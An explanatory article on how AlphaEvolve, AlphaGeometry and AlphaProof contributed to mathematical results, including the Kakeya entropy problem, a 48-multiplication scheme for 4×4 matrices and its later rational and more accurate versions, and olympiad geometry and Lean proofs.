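Tao's second paper came from search mode, where the programs themselves helped little. The arithmetic Kakeya problem concerns two random whole numbers, X and Y, which may depend on each other. The problem is to find how much less predictable X − Y can be than X, Y and X + Y. Entropy measures this unpredictability, and is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 2 bits for a choice among four equally likely values.

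For example, suppose that (X, Y) is equally likely to be (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 2) or (2, 0). Then X − Y is equally likely to be −1, 1, −2 or 2, so its entropy is 2 bits. X and Y are each 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 1/4, so each has an entropy of 1.5 bits. X + Y is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so its entropy is 1 bit. The entropy of X − Y is therefore 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33 times the largest of the other three entropies.

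The best known example had a ratio of 1.77898, and no example can exceed 11/6, or about 1.833. AlphaEvolve improved the record only in the eighth decimal place. It did better on a version that also involves X + 2Y, raising the record from 1.61226 to 1.668. The proven limit for that version is 1.75.

Georgiev and colleagues then had AlphaEvolve solve hundreds of versions of the problem at once, with other combinations of X and Y in place of X − Y. They plotted the resulting probabilities, which resembled bell curves restricted to whole numbers. Tao used this shape to prove that the best possible ratio for combinations of the form bX + aY approaches 2 as a and b grow, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log(2 + |a| + |b|).

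The bell curves led directly to the half of the proof that shows the ratio can get this close to 2. Tao guessed that it could get no closer and proved this with existing methods. The pattern was visible in the objects the search programs had found, so he didn't need to know how the programs worked.

### What a hint was worth

AlphaEvolve often needed help to produce its best results. Georgiev and colleagues found that it always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. Insightful advice in the prompt nearly always improved the results, and AlphaEvolve would then get as much as it could out of the advice while keeping to the general idea behind it.

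For the balanced sequences of pluses and minuses, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 by itself before progress slowed. Georgiev and colleagues then suggested trying sequences that are multiplicative or nearly so. In a multiplicative sequence, the sign at position 15, for example, is the product of the signs at positions 3 and 5. With this suggestion, AlphaEvolve reached 380 in the same amount of time, still far from the known maximum of 1,160.

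In another problem, AlphaEvolve broke the record only with a hint. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for n = 6. The goal is to minimise the square of the set's size divided by n, which here is 16/6, or about 2.667. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers with n = 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat it without advice, but it reached 2.6390 when Georgiev and colleagues showed it code for Singer difference sets, a known algebraic construction.

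Other researchers had guessed that 112 points could be placed on a 64×64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, but had failed to find such a set in months of trying. Georgiev and colleagues used the earlier constructions to suggest that a good set would probably be nearly symmetric, with most of its points near the edge, and that its axes might miss the centre of the grid. AlphaEvolve then found a set of 112 points after a few days.

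Telling AlphaEvolve that a better answer existed was sometimes enough for it to find one. Mathematicians also study Nikodym sets in the plane over finite fields with q = p² elements, which extend arithmetic modulo p much as the complex numbers extend the real numbers. When q is large, a known construction removes about q to the power 1.5 points from the plane. Without hints, AlphaEvolve removed far fewer, with the number growing only like q × log q. When Georgiev and colleagues told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it immediately found constructions with the right rate of growth and eventually matched the known size closely in several different ways.

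These comparisons are informal, but they make it hard to credit the search alone for the results. In some cases people had already narrowed the search to the kind of object they expected to find.

### Within reach of current mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were "already within reach of current mathematics". Nobody had found these constructions because working out the right combination of standard ideas for each problem took too much time. They say AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that need genuinely new, deep insights.

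Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. He and his colleagues weren't experts in many of the fields but got comparable results in a day or two. On a problem about routing traffic around a ring-shaped network, they improved a bound from 1.1 to 1.119 in hours instead of weeks. They thought a clever program written by a person could also have found AlphaEvolve's construction.

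Later work by people fits this judgement. One problem asks how many more differences than sums a pair of sets of whole numbers can have. For example, the members of {0, 1, 3} produce six distinct sums and seven distinct differences. Results are measured by an exponent, and a larger one is better. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 1.1447 to 1.1479 with a set of 2,003 numbers, and to 1.1584 with one of 54,265. Mathematicians have since reached 1.1731 with methods closer to those behind the original record.

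Johann Schellhorn also analysed and refined AlphaEvolve's packings of 11 and 12 hexagons inside a larger hexagon. He pointed out that AlphaEvolve had not made its final construction completely symmetric. A person would probably have tried a symmetric arrangement early on.

Another problem concerns how evenly the sum of two independent random numbers from the same distribution can be spread, with 1 as a perfect score. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Christopher Boyer and Zane Kun Li then independently reached 0.9016 using gradients, which show the direction in which a small change improves the score fastest. Georgiev and colleagues restarted the AlphaEvolve search, and within hours it also found that gradients worked well. It eventually reached 0.961 with a distribution made of 50,000 steps, so jagged that it is hard to plot.

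AlphaEvolve also exposed a mistake by the mathematicians using it. They thought they knew exactly which inequalities of a certain kind hold for polynomials whose roots add up to zero, and they asked AlphaEvolve for counterexamples to all the others. The polynomials it found did not rule out some of these. When the mathematicians inspected the polynomials, they realised they had not taken full account of the condition on the roots. They proposed two stronger inequalities, which the mathematician Quanyu Tang later proved.

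Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the system had also helped Tao and others solve some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had improved lower bounds on Ramsey numbers, the sizes at which a network must contain certain patterns. This is the company's own summary, and it doesn't specify what AlphaEvolve contributed to each result. In it, Tao says that mathematicians can now "quickly test potential inequalities for counterexamples" before they try to prove them.

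## The 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices and what people made of it

In May 2025 AlphaEvolve produced a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 products, one fewer than two levels of Strassen's method require. Since then, mathematicians have removed the need for complex numbers, cut the extra additions by about a third, and improved the accuracy. They have also shown that two of the products and a set of symmetries generate the other 46, but they cannot yet explain why 48 products are enough.

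### What one product saves

Applied recursively, the new scheme lowers the exponent from Strassen's log₄ 49 (about 2.8074) to log₄ 48 (about 2.7925).

Applied recursively, the scheme needs 48⁵ (about 255 million) multiplications for two 1,024×1,024 matrices. That is almost 10% fewer than Strassen's method, and the proportion saved grows with each further level of recursion.

### How AlphaEvolve rewrote the optimiser

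The program that found the 48-product scheme adjusts all the products at once, whereas AlphaTensor built its schemes one product at a time. Each of the 48 products has three lists of 16 coefficients, for a total of 2,304. The program starts with random values and measures how far the sum of the 48 tensors is from the cube that describes matrix multiplication. It then changes every coefficient slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

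This is an ordinary numerical method, and Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a simple version of it to start from. That version already used complex numbers, which include i, the square root of −1, so using complex coefficients was a human choice.

AlphaEvolve's task was to improve the program. The evaluator ran each new version on several matrix formats from several random starting points. It scored the version by the fewest products it reached for each format and by how often it reached that number.

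The best program came after 15 rounds of changes. It adds random noise to the target cube and to the coefficients, with the coefficient noise fading as the run goes on. It occasionally replaces coefficients with random values, a step labelled "hallucination" in the code. It penalises large coefficients and applies a gradually increasing penalty to those far from a whole number or a half. Novikov and colleagues call the changes "highly non-trivial". Most of them resemble standard ways of keeping an optimiser from getting stuck, though a person might not have tried this many together.

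The penalty for awkward coefficients matters because a numerical method only approximates a solution. Before checking a scheme, the evaluator rounds every coefficient to the nearest whole number or half. If the rounded scheme reproduces the cube exactly, it is correct, regardless of how the search found it.

The scheme also works for real matrices, because the imaginary parts cancel in the final answer. But multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so for real matrices the complex arithmetic could easily add more work than the scheme saves by using one fewer multiplication.

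### Older methods that swap factors

Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve was the first method to find such a scheme, after 56 years without an improvement on Strassen. One objection is that people had multiplied 4×4 matrices with 48 or fewer products long before. Winograd's method uses 48, and one that Abraham Waksman published in 1970 uses 46. Andreas Rosowski later removed the need to divide by 2 in Waksman's method. All three methods assume that xy = yx for the matrix entries.

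Winograd's method shows what this assumption buys. Suppose a row of A begins with p and q, and a column of B begins with w and x. The answer needs pw + qx, which normally takes two products. Winograd uses this instead:

pw + qx = (p + x)(q + w) − pq − xw

For p = 1, q = 2, w = 5 and x = 7, the right-hand side is 8 × 7 − 2 − 35 = 19, which is correct. The right-hand side has three products instead of two, but pq depends only on the row and xw only on the column, so the method can compute each once and reuse it.

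In a 4×4 multiplication, each of the 16 entries needs two products like (p + x)(q + w), which makes 32. Each of the four rows and four columns also needs two products, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48.

Multiplying out (p + x)(q + w) gives pq + pw + xq + xw. This contains xq, but the correct answer contains qx. The two are equal for numbers but usually not for blocks. For example, let q be the block with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let x be the block with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Then qx has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, while xq has its 1 in the bottom right corner.

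A program could still use Winograd's method at the last step, when the blocks have shrunk to single numbers. This would reduce the total by a fixed proportion but would not lower the exponent, because every level above would still need a scheme that keeps the factors in order. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some methods use fewer than 49 products but cannot be applied recursively. These methods do not undermine AlphaEvolve's claim, because they solve an easier problem.

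### Kaporin's earlier scheme

The stronger objection is that in 2024 Igor Kaporin published a 48-product scheme for complex 4×4 matrices that does keep the factors in order. He found it without a language model, using nonlinear least squares, which also adjusts coefficients to reduce the total squared error.

Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) proved in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that no change of coordinates turns Kaporin's scheme into one with real coefficients, whereas AlphaEvolve's scheme has a version whose coefficients are ordinary fractions. AlphaEvolve therefore did not simply rediscover Kaporin's scheme.

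Kaporin found a way to multiply complex 4×4 matrices with 48 products before AlphaEvolve did, so the claim that AlphaEvolve was first is wrong. AlphaEvolve's scheme proved more useful because it led to a version for real numbers.

### Removing the complex numbers

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) presented that version in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, first released in June 2025, about a month after AlphaEvolve's announcement. They looked for coordinates in which AlphaEvolve's scheme had no complex coefficients, rather than searching for a new scheme.

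Matrix multiplication allows this because (AV)(V⁻¹B) = AB for any invertible matrix V. One can also transform the rows of A and the columns of B, then reverse those changes in the answer. As with AlphaTensor's changes of basis, the number of products stays the same, but the coefficients can look completely different.

Dumas and colleagues rewrite Strassen's method with complex numbers to show that an algorithm can appear to need them when it doesn't. Multiplying the second row of A by −i turns the product (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) into (a₁ − i·a₄)(b₁ + b₄) and introduces i into other products as well.

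They used the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's scheme to find the right coordinates for it. A symmetry is a change of coordinates that rearranges the products of a scheme but leaves the scheme unchanged. Strassen's method has one that is easy to check by hand, which swaps the two rows and the two columns of every matrix. In A, a₁ trades places with a₄ and a₂ with a₃, and likewise in B and C. The product m₁ stays the same, while m₂ trades places with m₅, m₃ with m₄ and m₆ with m₇. All seven products can therefore be written down from this rule and four of them, m₁ and one from each pair.

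AlphaEvolve's scheme has at least 32 symmetries of this general kind. Applying them to one product generates 32 of the 48 products, and applying them to another generates the remaining 16, each twice. All 32 symmetries are combinations of just four. So to make the whole scheme rational, Dumas and colleagues only had to find coordinates that made two products and four symmetries rational.

They succeeded, and the resulting scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2. One of its shorter products is

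(a₂₁ − a₁₁ + a₃₁ − a₄₁)(b₁₂ − b₂₂ + b₁₄ − b₂₄)

where a₂₁ is the entry in row 2, column 1. One of the longer products multiplies a combination of eight entries of A by a combination of all 16 entries of B.

They did the same for AlphaEvolve's 63-product scheme for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, where the previous record was 66. Here the change of coordinates only multiplies some rows and columns by i.

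The symmetry is surprising, because AlphaEvolve's score did not reward it. It shows that a numerical search can find a highly symmetric scheme without being designed to look for one. AlphaTensor's score didn't reward symmetry either, and its 4×4 schemes rarely had the rotational symmetry that Fawzi and colleagues looked for. The two findings concern different symmetries, so they don't show that AlphaEvolve's schemes are more symmetric in general.

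### A test for disguised schemes

Moran and colleagues describe the method of Dumas and colleagues as clever use of symmetry combined with "educated guesses". Moran and colleagues replaced the guessing with a systematic test based on conjugation, which changes every i to −i. A scheme with rational coefficients contains no i, so conjugation leaves it unchanged. If a complex scheme is a rational one written in different coordinates, some change of coordinates must turn it into its conjugate. They look for that change by solving a system of linear equations.

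The equations for AlphaEvolve's 4×4 scheme have essentially one solution, which the method uses to construct a family of rational versions of the scheme. The method also proves that Kaporin's scheme has no rational version.

They also proved that AlphaEvolve's scheme has no version with only whole numbers. For each product in the scheme, they wrote the three coefficient lists as 4×4 matrices and multiplied them together. The trace of the result, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is the same in any coordinates. So is the trace of the matrix they got by multiplying the results for two different products. In a scheme with only whole numbers, all these traces would be whole numbers, but for one pair of products in AlphaEvolve's scheme the trace is 1/2.

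Changing coordinates therefore cannot remove the fractions from this scheme, while the complex numbers came only from the coordinates in which AlphaEvolve happened to find it. The proof does not rule out an unrelated 48-product scheme with whole numbers.

### Fewer additions

The first rational version needed a total of 315 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants besides its 48 products. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues had reduced this total to 204 by October 2026 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026).

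They again looked for better coordinates. The first rational version has 1,072 non-zero coefficients, and they found one with 624, which needs 230 operations besides the 48 multiplications. They then looked for a version in which as many coefficient lists as possible contain a single non-zero entry, because such a list requires no additions. The version they found has 760 non-zero coefficients but needs only 204 such operations.

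After the coordinates are chosen, many of the sums still overlap, so a program can save additions by computing a sum such as a₁₁ + a₂₁ once and using it in several products. Finding the shortest such program is very hard in general, so Dumas and colleagues used heuristics, including random walks. People set the goals for this stage, and software did much of the searching.

The table includes two levels of Winograd's variant of Strassen's method, which needs fewer additions than the original. The last column gives the coefficient of n raised to the exponent in the formula for the total number of operations.

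| Scheme | Products | Other operations | Leading constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen–Winograd, two levels | 49 | 156 | 5.73 |
| First rational version | 48 | 315 | 10.84 |
| Fewest non-zero coefficients | 48 | 230 | 8.19 |
| Most single-entry lists | 48 | 204 | 7.38 |

Saving one block multiplication is worth the extra additions only if the blocks are large enough. Multiplying two m×m blocks by the schoolbook method takes 2m³ − m² operations, and adding them takes m². The first rational version needs 159 more block operations than Strassen–Winograd, so it takes fewer operations in total only if the blocks have more than 80 rows. The version with 204 operations needs 48 more than Strassen–Winograd, so its blocks must have at least 25 rows.

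These figures are for a single level of recursion. If a program applies the scheme all the way down to single numbers, it makes the extra additions at every level, including at small sizes, where they take more work than they save. Judging by the leading constants, the version with 204 operations would then need matrices with roughly 24 million rows to beat Strassen–Winograd. A practical program would stop much earlier and use the school method for small blocks.

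Both methods need fewer operations if the program first converts the matrices to special coordinates and converts the answer back at the end. The constants then fall to 5.67 for the 48-product scheme and 5 for Strassen–Winograd.

These are counts of arithmetic operations, not measured running times. In their paper on the rational version, Dumas and colleagues say that a fast implementation still requires ordering the operations so that they use little temporary memory and make good use of the processor's cache.

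### Smaller rounding errors

Changing coordinates also affects how rounding errors grow. The rounding-error factor is 288 for the first rational version of the 48-product scheme and 144 for two levels of Strassen's method. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) reduced the scheme's factor to 148 in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*.

That factor assumes one knows only the size of the largest entry in each matrix. With another common measure of size, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries, the error bound grows like n to the power 2.772 for Strassen's method, 2.628 for the first rational version and 2.335 for the more accurate one. This last version also had smaller errors than earlier fast methods in tests on random matrices.

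To find a more accurate version of the scheme, Dumas and colleagues first searched for coordinates that minimised a measure of error. They then looked for coordinates that gave fewer non-zero coefficients, using only changes that preserved this measure, such as rotations. The resulting version needs 284 operations besides the multiplications, so users must choose between speed and accuracy.

### Whether anyone can explain it

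The scheme's coefficients are not optimal, so *ResearchEVO*, a 2026 paper, is misleading when it claims that no human can explain why they are optimal. AlphaEvolve's original coefficients were a poor choice for real matrices, and people have since found several better sets for different purposes. A change of coordinates could have changed almost any individual coefficient.

People can explain a good deal about the coefficients. The scheme can be rewritten without complex numbers but not without fractions, and two products and four symmetries determine all the rest. This description is much shorter than a list of 2,304 numbers, and it made the rational version possible.

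A shorter description doesn't explain why 48 products are enough. Without having seen the scheme, nobody could work out from general principles that these two products and these symmetries would give a correct method. Dumas and colleagues write that little is known about the symmetries of such schemes and that their "structural origins remain unclear". For most schemes, including this one, nobody has proved that the list of symmetries is complete.

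A better explanation could look like the one for Strassen's method, whose seven products Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore derived from symmetry in 2016. The same idea gives a scheme with n³ − n + 1 products for n×n matrices of every size. For 4×4 matrices that is 61 products, far more than 48, but the argument is useful because it applies to sizes other than the 2×2 case it started from. Nobody has published a comparable argument that starts from AlphaEvolve's scheme.

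The minimum may also be lower than 48, in which case *ResearchEVO* asks for an explanation of something that isn't true. Proving that 48 is the minimum would require ruling out every 47-product scheme for ordinary numbers, including those that look nothing like AlphaTensor's. Mathematicians have not proved the minimum even for 3×3 matrices.

### Flip graphs

While DeepMind was using neural networks, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer succeeded with a much simpler search. It starts from a correct scheme and makes small random changes that keep it correct.

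They call the basic change a flip. It applies to any two products that share a factor. For example, the school method for 2×2 matrices adds a₁b₁ to c₁ and a₁b₂ to c₂. A flip replaces the first product with a₁(b₁ + b₂). This adds an unwanted a₁b₂ to c₁, so the new scheme subtracts the second product from c₁ as well as adding it to c₂.

| | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | a₁b₁, added to c₁ | a₁b₂, added to c₂ |
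| After the flip | a₁(b₁ + b₂), added to c₁ | a₁b₂, added to c₂ and subtracted from c₁ |

With a₁ = 1, b₁ = 5 and b₂ = 6, the products before the flip are 5 and 6. After the flip they are 11 and 6, and c₁ receives 11 − 6 = 5, which is correct.

A flip changes the factors of two products but leaves the number of products the same. The new factors make new flips possible. After enough flips, two products may have the same pair of factors. A single product can then replace both, which makes the scheme one product shorter.

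A flip graph contains all the schemes that can be reached in this way and links any two that differ by one flip. The search moves through the graph at random and reduces the number of multiplications whenever it can. Because every scheme along the way is correct, the search doesn't have to reduce a tensor to zero, as AlphaTensor does, or round coefficients, as AlphaEvolve does. It needs no training and cannot predict whether a flip will help.

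Before the end of 2022, Kauers and Moosbauer had reached 95 products for 5×5 matrices modulo 2, one fewer than AlphaTensor.

Moosbauer and Michael Poole later searched only for symmetric schemes. In 2025 they found one for 5×5 matrices with 93 products, five fewer than AlphaTensor's best for ordinary arithmetic. As with FunSearch's admissible sets, requiring symmetry made the search smaller and improved the result, but it also excludes any better scheme that lacks the symmetry.

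The next table shows how the records for ordinary and complex arithmetic had changed by the time Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve.

| Format | AlphaTensor, 2022 | Best known before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 98 | 93 | 93 |

The table uses Novikov and colleagues' figure of 49 multiplications as the earlier record for 4×4 matrices, although Kaporin had reached 48 for complex matrices. AlphaEvolve improved on the best schemes Novikov and colleagues knew of for 14 formats, but only matched the flip graph result for 5×5 matrices.

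In October 2026, Dumas and colleagues still gave 48 as the fewest known products for multiplying 4×4 matrices when division by 2 is allowed, and 47 modulo 2. AlphaTensor's 4×4 result, the 47, has therefore stood for four years, whereas its 5×5 result modulo 2 lasted less than three months.

### Small schemes and the exponent

Mathematicians also study how low the exponent can go as matrices become arbitrarily large. Moran and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the best known upper bound was 2.371339, well below the 48-product scheme's 2.7925. A 4×4 scheme applied recursively would need 26 or fewer products to match that bound.

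The bound comes from Josh Alman and colleagues, who published it before AlphaEvolve existed. It builds on human theoretical work, dating back to the late 1970s, on how the number of products grows across families of very large tensors. Many of the methods from this work have such large hidden constants that they would save time only for matrices of astronomical size. A 4×4 scheme has a much worse exponent, but a programmer can implement it.

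## AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof: how mathematicians judge the style of the proofs

A matrix or sorting algorithm only has to work, but mathematicians also want a proof to show why its theorem is true. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad that people have also solved, so readers can compare the machine's proofs with human ones. Readers found AlphaGeometry's proofs long but their methods familiar. AlphaProof's ideas impressed one of its judges, but Lean users were amazed at how ugly its proofs were.

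### Adding a point when the engine is stuck

AlphaGeometry alternates between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine starts with the facts given in the problem and applies fixed rules, such as those for similar triangles, until it can deduce nothing new. It also writes statements about angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and works out their consequences. If the engine hasn't reached the goal, the language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine runs again.

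Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, illustrate this with a triangle in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine fails at first, so the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Two steps then complete the proof:

- Triangles ABD and ACD have matching sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. Angle ABD therefore equals angle ACD.
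- B, D and C lie on one line, so these are also the angles of the original triangle at B and C.

Many school textbooks give this proof. A shorter one, usually credited to Pappus of Alexandria, compares triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB, without adding a point. The sides match because AB = AC, so the angles at B and C are equal.

The language model learned to add points without seeing any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, let the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. In one example, the lines BH and CH are perpendicular to the opposite sides of a triangle ABC, and the conclusion is that AH is perpendicular to BC. The proof uses the points D and E where lines BH and CH meet those sides, but AH and BC can be drawn without them, so the training example presents D and E as points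 for the solver to add.

This process produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, and nine million of the proofs include added points. Some of the theorems were well known, but most lacked the symmetry of theorems that people choose to study.

### How much insight an added point takes

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 olympiad problems from 2000 on, and other researchers have since used the same set. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) combines AlphaGeometry with an older algebraic method. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) describes TongGeometry, which solved all 30. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) tests random auxiliary points and a heuristic for choosing better ones.

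| Solver | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by the language model GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Random points | 25 |
| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry with the algebraic method | 27 |
| Heuristic for adding points | 28 |
| TongGeometry | 30 |

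The result for random points suggests that a program can solve many of these problems without knowing which points are promising, if it can try enough of them and run a fast engine after each. An added point may therefore look like a flash of insight only because the proof leaves out the search that found it. However, the counts compare whole systems, so they don't show that AlphaGeometry's individual suggestions were no better than chance.

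### Long proofs from simple tools

AlphaGeometry's proof of problem 3 from 2015 has 109 logical steps and three added points. Trinh and colleagues found that the three problems on which contestants scored lowest also needed exceptionally long proofs from AlphaGeometry. Among the easier problems, proof length was almost uncorrelated with contestants' scores.

AlphaGeometry's proofs are long partly because it has what Trinh and colleagues call a "much lower-level toolkit" than people do, which they say makes the proofs harder to read. A person might, for example, place the diagram in the complex plane and replace a long series of steps about angles with a short calculation, but AlphaGeometry's language can't express such a proof.

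Evan Chen, an olympiad coach and former gold medallist, still liked the proofs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGeometry* (2024) quotes him calling the output "verifiable and clean" and saying that it uses angles and similar triangles "just as students do". He contrasts it with an imaginary program that produces pages of coordinate algebra. By that standard the proofs are clean, since every step belongs to school geometry, but they may still be long or poorly organised. His praise is therefore compatible with the complaint about low-level steps. A coach of the US olympiad team also recommended full marks for AlphaGeometry's solutions to olympiad problems from 2000 and 2015.

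Problem 1 from 2004 defines a point O as the midpoint of a side and asks for a proof that another point lies on that side. AlphaGeometry traced its proof back to the premises, and the proof never used the fact that O was the midpoint. This showed that the theorem holds more generally, at least in AlphaGeometry's version, which requires only that the other point lie on the line through the side, not necessarily between its ends.

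### AlphaGeometry 2 and the point E

AlphaGeometry 2 has a larger language for stating problems than AlphaGeometry, an engine whose core runs over 300 times faster, and several searches that share the facts they prove. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 42 of 50 problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024, while an average gold medallist would solve 40.9.

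The system still relies heavily on search. When the language model gave only its most probable suggestion, without a tree of alternatives, the system solved two of the 26 problems that need added points. With 32 varied suggestions, it solved nine.

Some of AlphaGeometry 2's methods are familiar to contestants. For example, suppose two lines meet at X and the task is to prove that X lies on a circle. AlphaGeometry 2 can define X′ as a point where the first line meets the circle, prove that X′ lies on the second line, and conclude that X and X′ are the same point. Chervonyi and colleagues had to redesign the engine to allow this, because the old one could not handle two names for one point.

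In problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad, I is the centre of the circle inscribed in triangle ABC, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. X and Y are points on BC other than B and C. The line through X parallel to AC touches the inscribed circle, and so does the line through Y parallel to AB. The task is to prove that angles KIL and XPY add up to 180°.

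AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the program added the point E on the line BI that makes AEB a right angle. This creates several pairs of similar triangles, including ALE and IPC. L is equally far from A and E because it is the midpoint of AB, the longest side of the right-angled triangle AEB. P is equally far from I and C. The two triangles are similar because the angles ALE and IPC both equal the angle at B in triangle ABC.

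One way to finish from there is as follows:

- Because ALE and IPC are similar, AL/AE = CP/CI.
- Triangles AEI and CIX each have a right angle and an angle half as large as the one at C, so they are similar too, and AE/AI = CI/CX.
- Multiplying these equations gives AL/AI = CP/CX. The angles LAI and PCX are both half the angle at A, so triangles LAI and PCX are similar. Angle AIL therefore equals angle CXP.
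- The same argument with B and C swapped shows that angle AIK equals angle BYP.

Angles AIL and AIK add up to angle KIL. Angles CXP and BYP are two angles of triangle XPY, so they and the third angle, XPY, add up to 180°.

A well-known human solution adds a different point, T, the reflection of A in I. Since I, K and L are then the midpoints of AT, AC and AB, the lines IK and IL are parallel to TC and TB, so angle KIL equals angle BTC. This solution is arguably neater, because adding T removes the need for both midpoints at once. But E is the foot of a perpendicular from A, which is an ordinary point for a contestant to add.

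Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts and olympiad medallists find "superhuman creativity" in many of the system's solutions, but they don't name these judges when they make this claim. The system also lacks several techniques that strong contestants use, such as inversion, which can turn circles into lines. Without them, it needs more added points and longer proofs, so some constructions that look creative may only be making up for a missing technique.

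### How AlphaProof searches for a formal proof

AlphaProof, which later formalised AlphaEvolve's Kakeya result, covers the rest of olympiad mathematics. It works in Lean, where a user builds a proof by issuing commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the list of known facts and remaining goals.

Suppose the goal is to find a prime number larger than n. One tactic can define p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 greater than 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The two remaining goals are to show that p is prime and that p is larger than n. p is prime because a number's smallest factor greater than 1 is prime. If p were no larger than n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore 1, which is impossible.

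Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat this as a game like AlphaTensor's. The moves are tactics, and a neural network again guides a tree search. Each tactic has a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal, as in the example, the search must prove every part, but only the longest branch counts towards the reward.

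The network trained first on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib. Reinforcement learning required many more problems than people had written in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues used a version of Gemini to translate problems into Lean. It turned about one million problems into 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each. A mistranslated problem was still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. Lean checked each attempt, and the network learned from the successful ones.

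AlphaProof can also train for a single hard problem. Gemini writes simpler versions, generalisations, possible intermediate results and analogous problems, then bases more on the successful ones. After removing duplicates, Hubert and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of variants for each problem. AlphaProof trains on these while continuing to attempt the original. The researchers compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to students to solve a related problem when stuck, though a student might try three or four.

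AlphaProof solved 43.7% of 258 past olympiad problems with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's chips, and 58.3% when it also had 500 chip-days of extra training per problem. It solved about three quarters of the number theory and algebra problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

### The 2024 olympiad

Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand after the contest released them. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong ones for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

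| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | – |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | – |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the four solutions by the olympiad's rules and gave each full points. The total of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. Contestants have only two sessions of four and a half hours, so the score is not a fair measure of speed. Solving Problem 6 was still a striking success, since only five of the 609 contestants did so.

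### A function that rounds up

Problem 6, as *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024) gives it, concerns functions that turn fractions or whole numbers into others. For every x and y, at least one of these equations must hold:

- f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
- f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The question is how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single function of this kind. The answer is 2, though a contestant might well guess 1, because simple examples such as f(x) = x and f(x) = −x give only 0.

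The function f(x) = 2⌈x⌉ − x shows this, where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number. The sum is 1 + (−1) = 0 for r = 1 and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 for r = 0.5.

The function qualifies because at least one of the two equations always holds, depending on how far x and y rise when rounded up. The first holds if x rises at least as far as y, and the second holds if y rises at least as far as x. For x = 0.5 and y = 0.7, the increases are 0.5 and 0.3, so the first equation should hold. Its left side is f(0.5 + 1.3) = f(1.8) = 2.2, and its right side is 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2.

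The other half of the solution proves that no function of this kind gives three values. This leaves open whether the maximum is 1 or 2, so AlphaProof also needed an example with two values.

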